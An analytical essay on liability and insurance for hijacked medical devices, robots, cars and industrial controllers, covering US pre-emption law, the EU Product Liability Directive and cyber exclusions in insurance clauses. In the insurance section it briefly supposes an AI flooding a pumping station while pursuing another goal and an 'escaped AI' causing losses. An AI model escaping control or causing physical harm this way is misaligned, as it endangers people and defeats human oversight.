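If a hijacked device injured a patient, the patient's right to sue the manufacturer could depend on how the device reached the market. The riskiest devices, including pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit clinical data. Many others, including most hospital infusion pumps, go through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

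In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure and the patient sued its manufacturer. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the catheter had premarket approval. Federal law forbids states to impose device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them, and the Court held that a jury's verdict under state law would impose such a requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker component that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). The FDA had compared that component with an older one but had set no specific safety requirements for it. The Court noted that a premarket approval took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average and a 510(k) review about 20.

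A patient injured by a hijacked infusion pump could therefore argue that a safer design would have stopped the hijacker. Patients with hijacked pacemakers usually could not make that argument, so pacemaker manufacturers face less risk from lawsuits, even though their devices are more dangerous.

The Court's majority defended the bar by arguing that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, while the FDA also considers the patients it helped. This argument is reasonable for a catheter but weaker for hijacking, because criminals' tools improve and a radio link that the FDA approved ten years ago may be easy to break now.

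*Riegel* allows state claims that match federal requirements. If a manufacturer ignored its duty under section 524B to fix a critical flaw as soon as possible, an injured patient might sue on that basis. But courts disagree about how specific the federal requirement must be, and "as soon as possible" is rather vague. Congress could settle this by continuing to bar claims over design choices that the FDA reviewed, while expressly allowing claims over flaws that the manufacturer learned about later and failed to fix.

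Manufacturers of 510(k) devices may now argue that security reviews under section 524B should protect them from lawsuits too. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the section sets general duties for all connected devices, while *Riegel* relied on requirements specific to one device.

### Hospitals as owners

Hospitals own most of the large devices, and many of these are old. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the example of an MRI scanner that still works after decades but no longer receives security updates. It also cites an FBI notice reporting that 53% of medical and other internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws in January 2022. Section 524B does not cover devices whose manufacturers applied for FDA authorization before March 2023, unless the manufacturer applies again to change the device.

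The FDA generally does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain their equipment. Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to assess and reduce the risks to electronic patient data, but they don't address the risk that a pump storing no patient data could deliver a fatal dose.

A hospital usually depends on the manufacturer for patches, and some organisations told GAO that manufacturers may charge extra for protections such as encryption. The FDA's guidance says manufacturers should have a process for transferring the risk to users when support ends. A hospital notified of this transfer can't claim it didn't know about the risk, but it may not be able to afford a new scanner.

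A hospital can still put an old device on a separate network. Suppose a group of old pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a hijack that kills a patient, with damages of $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. A separate network would cost $3,000 a year and halve the risk, while new pumps would cost $150,000 a year. A strictly liable hospital would pay for the network and keep the pumps, which seems the right decision, since the money for new pumps would probably save more patients elsewhere. American courts usually require proof that a hospital was negligent, so strict liability for hijacks would be a real change. Strict liability would suit a large hospital better than a rural one close to bankruptcy.

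A rule limited to hijacked devices would miss the better-documented harm to patients, which has come from attacks on hospitals' ordinary computers and suppliers. In 2020, ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to divert a seriously ill woman, who died, although prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death. In London, a 2024 attack on a blood-testing company contributed to a patient's death, according to King's College Hospital.

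### What would work for cars and robots

A regulator can practicably review a product's security before sale, even if the manufacturer later sells millions, because it reviews the model and not each unit. Europe already does this for cars through type approval, but most robot manufacturers can certify their own products. A regulator could ask a humanoid robot's manufacturer for what section 524B requires: a plan for handling flaws, a component list and quick fixes for critical problems. Delay would also do less harm than in medicine, because selling a laundry robot ten weeks late is unlikely to affect anyone's health.

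The update process for medical devices is harder to copy for cars and robots. The pacemaker recall involved fewer than half a million American patients, who had regular appointments with trained staff. Car and robot owners, who may number many millions, have no equivalent appointments. Automatic updates could reach more of them than in-person visits could, but a manufacturer would have to make sure that an update never started while the car was moving or the robot was carrying someone.

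The FDA is also an unusually strong regulator, with experienced reviewers and decades of authority over what manufacturers may sell. Even so, GAO has urged it to plan its staffing for recalls, some of which take longer to close than its three-month goal. Medical Device Network quotes an expert who expects the FDA to start auditing how well manufacturers' security works after sale, which would take more staff. A new robot regulator without enough engineers might check only whether the paperwork was complete.

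Legislators should not copy the bar on lawsuits. A patient can discuss a pacemaker's risks with a doctor and benefits from the device, but a pedestrian hit by a hijacked delivery robot never agreed to the risk. If Congress requires security approval for robots, it should state that approval does not prevent an injured person from suing the manufacturer.

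## Manufacturer liability for products that can be hacked

A right to sue the manufacturer is of little use to an injured person who can't prove what was wrong with the software. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law partly to make this easier. Under product liability law, the manufacturer of a defective product is usually strictly liable for the harm it does. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had "after 9 December", until a correction in May 2026.)

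Suppose a Chinese company sells a household robot to a family in Germany in January 2028. In March, a researcher tells the company that anyone within Bluetooth range can take control of the robot, and the company does nothing. In September, a stranger in the street takes over the robot and makes it grab a visitor's arm, breaking it. The robot also crushes her phone and a laptop that she uses only for work. The police never find the stranger.

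### Whom the visitor can sue

Under Article 8, the visitor can sue the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of any defective component, such as the Bluetooth module. Because the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop is liable only if she cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. She therefore doesn't have to enforce a German judgment in China. The family that owns the robot is not liable under Article 8.

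A business that owns a machine can, however, be liable as its manufacturer. This applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A care home that reprogrammed a laundry robot to lift residents might therefore be liable as if it had built the robot. Article 4 also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. On a literal reading, that could include a chemical company whose engineers write the programs for its PLCs.

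### Software, servers and security flaws

Article 4 expressly makes software a product. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A digital service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The servers that let people steer a DJI vacuum by phone would probably qualify, so an error in them that let strangers steer it could make the vacuum itself defective. Ordinary internet access does not qualify, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective, which matters for drones and balancing robots.

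Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including security requirements that affect safety and the other products likely to be connected to it. A successful attack does not by itself prove a defect. A manufacturer that had tested its robot thoroughly could argue that nobody is entitled to expect it to resist a government's best hackers. The visitor's case is much stronger, because the company had known for six months about a flaw that anybody nearby could exploit.

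Article 11 lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew, and it covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. The researcher's report in March therefore rules out the defence here. Even for unreported flaws, the defence will probably weaken as AI gets better at finding them. Some countries do not allow the defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith.

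### Responsibility after the sale

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability for defects that arose after a product left the factory. Article 11 keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, a robot manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot's encryption was secure when it left the factory and was only broken later.

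The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries that result from their failure to supply updates, though it does not itself require them to supply any. An injured person's right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, so a company could be liable for a missing update well after the Cyber Resilience Act's five-year minimum support period. Some companies might try to avoid this liability by shutting down their update servers to end their control over the product earlier. This would make products less safe, and the companies might still be liable, because a court can consider a product's expected lifespan. It could find that a robot built to last ten years was defective if its security support was always going to end after two.

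### Proving what went wrong inside the robot

The visitor must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under Article 9, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the researcher's emails, its own test results and the robot's logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. Article 9 partly fills the gap in the Machinery Regulation's rules on logs.

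Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the visitor shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm. The company clearly broke its duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to fix known flaws, but it could argue that this duty is meant to protect networks and data, not to prevent physical injuries. The court must also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Seizing a visitor seems to be an obvious malfunction, although the company might reply that the robot correctly carried out the stranger's commands.

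If a case is so complex that the visitor would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its connection to her injury, the court must require her to show only that it was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this lower standard easier to meet. That might conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than it is.

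Under these rules, the visitor may not have to prove that the robot was hijacked. If she can prove that the robot was defective, it makes little difference whether a stranger exploited the defect or the robot malfunctioned by itself.

### When the owner ignores an update

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a security flaw. This is nearly the reverse of the English rule in *Box v Jubb*, under which a stranger's act frees a reservoir owner from liability. The visitor can recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which bears the risk that nobody finds the hijacker.

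The court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the injury. This could affect the robot's owner but not the visitor, who had no control over its updates, and it shouldn't affect the owner's young child either.

The visitor's claim is less certain if the company released a fix in April and the family ignored it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. But if the flaw was there from the start, like Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, she can argue instead that the robot was defective when it was sold and that the family's neglect was just another contribution by a third party. If the robot was reasonably secure when sold and became unsafe later, she would probably have no claim against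 the manufacturer.

| Situation | Visitor's claim against the manufacturer | Owner's claim if the owner is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer released no fix | Full | Full |
| Owner ignored a fix for a flaw present at sale | Probably full | Reduced or refused |
| Owner ignored a fix for a danger that arose after sale | Probably none | Probably none |

The last row is where strict hijack liability for owners would help the visitor most, provided the family could pay.

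### Losses and older products outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation under Article 5. The visitor can recover her medical costs, lost earnings and the value of her phone, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. She cannot recover anything for the laptop, because Article 6 excludes property used only for professional purposes. The family cannot claim for damage to the robot itself.

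These limits exclude most of the harm from hijacked routers and much of the harm from industrial controllers. OVH could not have claimed under the directive for the Mirai attack, nor could a factory claim for machines that a hijacker ruined. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy don't qualify either, so a family whose robot secretly filmed them would have to claim under another law. The directive is much better suited to cars, drones, robots and medical devices, which can injure people.

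It should also help car insurers recover money from manufacturers. If national law or a contract provides for it, an insurer that has compensated a pedestrian can take over the pedestrian's claim and benefit from the same rules on evidence. German insurers might therefore recover a larger share of what they pay after a hijack, which would give carmakers more reason to prevent hijacks.

Article 15 also forbids national caps on what a manufacturer owes. Germany's previous law capped liability at €85 million for all the deaths and injuries that one defect caused. If a fleet-wide takeover had injured 10,000 people with losses of €50,000 each, each person would have received €8,500. Under the new directive, the manufacturer would owe the full €500 million, although it may not have that much.

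Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive. That includes the 2020 Nissan Leaf, the DJI vacuums that Azdoufal could steer and the humanoids that Europeans have already bought. An old product could come under the new rules if an update substantially changes it, because the recitals treat the changed product as new. An update that let a 2025 robot lift people might count as a substantial change, but an ordinary security patch would not.

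A directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until a country has put it into national law. By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany followed in October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four of the 27 countries were therefore ready for the deadline. Sweden planned to start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). An injured person in a country that missed the deadline could ask the court to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for failing to act.

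### American suits over Jeeps, Kias and Hyundais

In the United States, the main lawsuit over hackable cars failed without a decision on whether they were defective. Shortly after the Jeep demonstration in 2015, owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, which made the entertainment system, in *Flynn v. FCA*. None of their cars had been hacked, but they argued that they had paid too much for vehicles with a dangerous flaw. The court certified the case as a class action but dismissed it in 2020 because the owners lacked standing, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have suffered a real injury. An appeals court agreed in 2022. By that stage of the case, the owners needed evidence that they had overpaid, but they had relied on their allegations.

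In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017), another appeals court rejected a similar case because the risk of hacking was too speculative. Neither decision prevents a pedestrian from suing after a real hijack. The Jeep owners would also have failed under the new European directive, which doesn't compensate people for the reduced value of a defective product. In both the United States and Europe, a manufacturer may therefore owe its customers little under product liability law until somebody is hurt, and before then the responsibility to act falls mainly on regulators.

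Courts have been more receptive to claims where thieves actually exploited the weakness. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, which stops a car starting without the right key. According to an insurance industry institute, 26% of their 2015 models had one as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. After social media videos showed how to start the cars with a USB plug, thefts rose sharply. By February 2023, the federal road safety agency had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

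The companies agreed that year to a settlement with owners worth about $200 million. Cities also sued over the cost of policing and the danger from stolen cars. In November 2023, a federal judge in California let most of the cities' claims go forward, rejecting the argument that the thieves' crimes freed the companies from responsibility. The thefts were a foreseeable result of leaving out the immobilisers. In December 2025, the companies settled with 35 state attorneys general. They agreed to offer free ignition protectors, which could cost more than $500 million, and to fit immobilisers in all future cars for the American market.

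These cases are the closest American parallel to a fleet-wide takeover, because leaving out one inexpensive safeguard exposed millions of cars to theft. But the 2023 ruling came before any trial, so it shows only that such claims can survive an early challenge. The thefts were also easy to foresee, because the method was public and other manufacturers had already adopted the safeguard. A carmaker hit by an unknown software flaw could argue more strongly that the hijacker alone was responsible. That argument is much harder to make under European law, where a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product is defective.

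American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines products mainly as tangible property. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in New Jersey to help decide which defendants to release before trial was not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The disagreement matters less for a car or a robot, which is plainly a product, but it could matter a great deal if the flaw is in an app or a server run by a separate company.

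Many states also require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. This would be easy to show for Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, because Boston Dynamics gives each robot its own key. Showing it for a subtle programming error could require expensive experts, although American plaintiffs usually have broader access to a company's documents than Europeans do, even under the new rules.

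### The case for manufacturer liability

Alan Butler's *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* (2017) argues that existing American product liability law could make manufacturers pay for damage done with their hacked devices. Manufacturers can prevent hacks more cheaply than anyone else, while buyers can't judge a device's security and have little reason to care about harm to strangers. The argument is convincing for default passwords, which cost almost nothing to eliminate. It would also let the victim of a botnet attack sue one manufacturer instead of thousands of households. However, a botnet may contain devices from many manufacturers, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses.

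In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), Rebecca Crootof bases manufacturers' responsibility on their continuing power over devices they have sold. Her main concern is companies that deliberately interfere with devices, such as by remotely disabling a car when a borrower misses a payment, and use contract terms to avoid liability for the consequences. She argues that this continuing relationship should create a continuing duty to the people it endangers. The duty could reasonably extend to hijacks through the backend, because hijackers want the same power to disable a car remotely. The European directive similarly treats the ability to supply updates as control.

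Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) uses a rule from car accident law to answer the common objection that no company can write complex software without flaws. Carmakers can't prevent every crash, but American courts expect them to design cars that limit injuries. Similarly, a court could ask whether a hijacked robot's grip was stronger than its chores required, or whether its motors had a limit that software could not override. An engineer can answer those questions without proving that the code should have been perfect.

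In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky raise an economic objection that is harder to answer. They argue that market pressure and regulation already make many widely sold products safer, and that lawsuits are an expensive way to add to this. They estimate that each dollar paid to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. But market pressure is weak when the likely victim is a visitor or pedestrian who did not choose the product. The paper's argument therefore seems stronger against lawsuits over minor losses than against compensation for injuries such as a broken arm.

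Liability may also favour large companies. A security team that costs €1 million a year adds €5 to the annual cost of each robot for a company with 200,000 robots in use, but €500 for a company with 2,000. Critics worry that liability will discourage new products. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair when every robot shares the same password, but less fair when complex software has an obscure flaw, because robot manufacturers face attackers who constantly look for new flaws and charger manufacturers don't.

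Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, would probably stop publishing it if they could owe damages for every injury involving it. Article 2 therefore exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a robot manufacturer builds such software into its product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for flaws in the software. This seems right, since the manufacturer chose the software and earns money from the robot. The rule also gives companies a reason to pay for security work on the free software they use.

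Small commercial software firms get less protection. Under Article 12, they can agree with a manufacturer that it will not try to recover from them any compensation it has paid, but an injured person can still sue them directly. A five-person firm that supplies one component of a popular robot could therefore face claims far larger than its assets. The robot's manufacturer may not be able to pay either, especially if it is a start-up that closes before its robots wear out. Article 8 allows but does not require countries to compensate victims through a fund in such cases, and the directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

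## Insurance for physical damage from hijacked equipment

Small software firms, towns and start-ups can owe hijack victims more than they can pay, and insurance is the usual remedy. The insurer pays the damages up to the policy's limit, and the premium can give the customer a reason to take care. But since 2019, insurers have excluded hacking from many policies that would otherwise cover ruined machinery or injured people, so many owners would be uninsured if a legislature made them liable for hijacks now.

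Suppose a hijacker takes over the PLC at a town's pumping station and floods the building. The water ruins $2 million of motors and electrical equipment. It also damages neighbouring houses and injures a visiting electrician, and the town owes the neighbours and the electrician $3 million. The town needs property insurance for the ruined equipment and liability insurance for the $3 million it owes.

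### Paying for the risk in advance

If the chance of this hijack is 1 in 100 a year, the town's expected damages to other people are $30,000 a year, and an insurer would have to charge at least that. A contractor who charged $10,000 a year and halved the chance would save the insurer $15,000 a year in expected claims. If the insurer passed that saving on, the town would gain $5,000 a year by hiring the contractor, even if it could not pay $3 million itself. Premiums can influence judgment-proof owners because the owners have to pay them every year, whether or not a hijack happens.

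The incentive shrinks if the policy has a low limit. With a limit of $1 million, the insurer would expect to pay only $10,000 a year, and the contractor would save it $5,000, half of the fee. If a law required only a small amount of cover, the electrician could be left short of money and the controller could stay connected to the internet.

Shavell's work on compulsory insurance suggests that the insurer must also be able to see what the town does. The insurer can scan the internet for exposed controllers, as the Georgia Tech researchers did, but it can't tell from outside whether the town's contractor uses the same password in 20 other towns.

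### Silent cyber and the Lloyd's mandate

For years, most property and liability policies did not mention hacking. Insurers call cyber losses that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes "silent cyber". An "all risks" property policy covers any physical damage it doesn't exclude, so the town could have argued that its policy covered the flood regardless of who had started the pumps. Few insurers had charged for the risk of hacking.

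Insurers designed separate cyber policies for stolen data and locked computers. These policies pay for investigators, data recovery, lost income and privacy claims, but commonly exclude injuries and damage to physical property. Some insurers offer cover for property damage as an extra. The opening summary of Hiscox's *Cyber and data insurance* (2023), a British policy, lists "cyber property damage" among the covers that customers must check they have bought. The summary of Hiscox's *Cyber and data insurance* (2024) lists "bricking" (an attack that makes a device useless) instead.

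In January 2019, Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers sell cover, agreed. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd’s customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, announced that every policy would have to expressly cover or exclude cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from 1 January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability policies and reinsurance in 2020 and 2021.

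Lloyd's let insurers decide whether to provide or exclude cover. Most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, according to Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage*. Lockton is a broker that earns money by arranging replacement cover, but the standard clauses support its claim.

### What the standard clauses do to the flooded station

The oldest clause still in common use is CL380, a marine insurance clause published by the International Underwriting Association as the *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (2003). It excludes losses from using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm", so the town would get nothing if the hijacker meant to flood the station. If an intruder had changed a setting out of curiosity, or an AI had flooded the station as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, the town could argue that nobody had used the computer to inflict harm.

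The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents Lloyd's insurers, published two stricter clauses in November 2019. The first, LMA5400, the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement*, excludes any loss from a "cyber act", which includes unauthorised use of a computer, or a "cyber incident", which is an error or failure. Its definition of a computer includes microcontrollers, so a PLC almost certainly counts, and the intruder's motive is irrelevant. The clause restores cover only for a fire or explosion that results from a cyber incident that involves no cyber act. The town's loss meets neither condition, because an intruder caused it and the damage came from water. The exclusion applies whatever else contributed to the loss, so the town would still have no cover if a blocked drain had made the flood worse.

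Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020) compares the first clause with LMA5401, which has no exception for fire or explosion. Under LMA5401, the town would have no cover even if its own engineer's typing error set the station on fire.

| Clause in the property policy | Hijacker floods the station | Staff error floods it | Staff error starts a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
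| CL380 | Excluded if the hijacker meant harm | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| LMA5400 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| LMA5401 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

People still dispute whether CL380 applies to accidents, according to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's marketing paper. BMS also says that the clauses most London property insurers had used since 2001 covered a fire or explosion caused by a virus, but the two new LMA clauses do not if the cause was malicious. It gives the example of a German steel mill where hackers made staff lose control of a blast furnace. A German government report called the damage massive. Neither LMA clause would cover an explosion at a hijacked chemical plant, which is perhaps the case that best fits Buterin's proposal.

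Liability cover can disappear in the same way. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025), a model clause for Canadian liability policies, excludes any liability arising from a cyber act or incident. With that clause in its policy, the town would have to pay the $3 million itself. For employers' liability outside the United States, however, the Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists only wording that affirms cyber cover. This may be because Britain and some other countries require employers to buy that insurance, which is an encouraging precedent for compulsory cover.

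Owners can buy back some of the property cover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) describes two clauses that cover terrorism or sabotage by cyber means. Both pay for physical damage up to a sublimit, and the second also pays for the resulting business interruption. If the hijacker's act met the policy's definition of sabotage, the town could replace at least some of its motors. Neither clause would pay the neighbours or the electrician, because both cover only the policyholder's own property.

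### Exclusions for attacks by governments

A town that bought a cyber policy with the property damage option would face another exclusion. In August 2022, Lloyd's told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) explains that such attacks may be designed to disrupt a whole country, and so could cause losses throughout the market. It sorts the resulting clauses into seven types. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack, while others exclude only attacks that are part of a war or seriously impair a country. Since July 2024, Lloyd's has required syndicates to include a compliant clause in new cyber policies.

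The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, is one of the milder versions. It excludes a state's cyber operation if it forms part of a war or the immediate preparation for one. It also excludes an operation that does major harm to a country's security, or that disrupts essential services such as utilities enough to do major harm to the country's functioning. One flooded pumping station would not meet the second test, but the first applies however small the damage. If Iran directed the July 2026 water attacks, an insurer could argue that they were part of the war and refuse to pay for even a minor flood.

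The insurer would have to prove that a state was responsible. The government's official attribution can count as evidence, but the clause does not require it. A utility might therefore spend months arguing with its insurer about intelligence reports that neither has seen.

This exclusion applies only to operations by a state or under its direction or control, so an AI acting on its own would not trigger it. The town's cyber insurer might therefore have to pay for a flood if an escaped AI caused it, but not if an Iranian officer did.

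### Merck and the meaning of "warlike"

Insurers wrote these detailed clauses while disputing a much older one, the war exclusion. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian company's accounting software to businesses in at least 64 countries. It infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total, disrupting manufacturing and research. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a $150 million deductible, and the policies expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that hackers working for Russia were very likely responsible.

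In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck against eight insurers that were still disputing $699,475,000. The insurers had argued that the word "hostile" in the policy exclusion covered any government action that showed ill will. The court replied that judges must read exclusions narrowly and that this one required military action, so it did not matter whether Russia was behind the malware. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

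The insurers appealed again but settled just before argument in the state's highest court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022, so no state supreme court has decided the point.

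The trial judge had criticised Merck's insurers in December 2021 for leaving their wording unchanged as cyberattacks became common. Lloyd's demanded explicit exclusions eight months later. The ruling probably encouraged this but cannot be the only cause, since the LMA had published its first model clauses a few weeks before the ruling. *Merck* would help the flooded town only if the property policy had an old war exclusion and no cyber exclusion. It would help less if the attack happened during an armed conflict, because the court stressed that NotPetya had hit Merck outside one.

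### Hacked cars and robots

Car insurance protects other people better than it protects the car's owner. A policy from the German insurer Verti excludes damage caused by force majeure, war, civil unrest or nuclear energy, but only the nuclear energy exclusion applies to liability to other people. If a foreign government hijacked customers' cars, Verti could not use the war exclusion to refuse claims from injured pedestrians, but it might use it to refuse customers' claims for their own wrecked cars. It is unclear whether a hijack outside an armed conflict would count as an act of war under such wording.

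Home insurance is harder to predict. The Lloyd's Market Association's *UK Property Cyber Clauses* (2019) announced two cyber exclusions the association had drafted for British homes and businesses, one full and one limited, which insurers are free to change or leave out. Lambeth Council's *Leaseholders Endorsements* (2024), from the insurance for flats in a London borough, defines a "cyber act" in almost the same words as LMA5400. That definition would include a stranger making a household robot turn on the gas hob. Under a full exclusion, the household would have no cover for the resulting kitchen fire, although the policy would have covered the same fire if a pet had turned on the hob.

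In practice, the household might be paid, because an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and the kitchen fire may have destroyed the robot's records.

If the robot injures a visitor, the household would need the liability part of its home policy. Many such policies cover accidental injuries for which the household is legally liable and do not mention robots, so this is another example of silent cyber. If a law made households strictly liable, they would probably claim under these policies at first. Insurers could add an exclusion at the next renewal, and few customers would notice.

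### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurers can cope with many accidents if the accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 utilities, each with a 1 in 100 chance a year of a $1 million hijack. It expects 100 claims a year. If the hijacks are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so the insurer will very rarely have more than 130. It needs to hold about $30 million beyond the $100 million it expects to pay. If investors want a 5% annual return on that $30 million, the cost is $150 a year per utility.

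Now suppose all 10,000 utilities use the same remote-access software, and there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that hijackers exploit a flaw in it at all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion. Investors would want $495 million a year for providing the extra $9.9 billion, or $49,500 per utility. Each utility would then pay nearly $60,000 a year for cover against an expected loss of $10,000. Insurers could instead lower their limits or exclude hijacks, as many have done.

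Insurers use the term "correlated loss" for claims that tend to occur together. They can spread their risk by covering both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, since one doesn't make the other more likely. But equipment in both places may run the same software, so a single flaw could lead to claims in both at once. A hijacking of an entire fleet of cars would be an extreme case.

In one published scenario, a coordinated attack spread by email causes $85 billion to $193 billion of economic damage worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd’s to Require Cyber Cover Clarity in Re/Insurance Policies* (2019). That attack would mainly interrupt business. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack closer to a hijack, in which hackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power.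 The economic cost ranges from $243 billion in the mildest version to more than $1 trillion in the worst, and insurers pay between $21 billion and $71 billion. Both scenarios are stress tests rather than forecasts, and the insured share would probably be smaller now because *Business Blackout* predates the LMA exclusions.

### Government backstops in 2026

Governments already share the cost of terrorism with insurers. The US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after terrorism cover had almost disappeared. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and losses pass a threshold, the government pays most of what insurers owe above a deductible. It has never had to pay, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

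The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted to extend it in June 2026, and the Senate passed a bill on 28 September that would continue it until 2034. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two bills set different thresholds, so Congress still had to agree on one version.

Extending the programme would not make it a backstop for hijacks. The government shares only losses that insurers have agreed to cover, so it pays nothing for a flood that LMA5401 excludes. Snape (2026) warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop* that cyberterrorism and policy exclusions could leave businesses exposed. The programme does not include home or car insurance. Certification also requires that one or more individuals acted to coerce the public or influence the government, which rules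 out attacks by most criminals and presumably by an AI acting alone. Recamara (2026) reports in *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* that Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal but called cyber risk unfinished business.

Britain has gone a little further. In 2018, its government-backed terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, began covering physical damage to commercial property from cyberterrorism, including flood damage. But it excludes attacks by anyone a foreign government controls, so it would not cover most known attacks on power grids.

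A separate public scheme for cyber catastrophes would fill these gaps. The government could avoid subsidising careless utilities by refusing to reinsure any site that leaves its controllers open to the internet.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

The evidence on whether insurers improve security is mixed, and most of it concerns office computers. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that insurers had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked reliable data on which precautions worked, and competition had discouraged them from demanding much of their customers.

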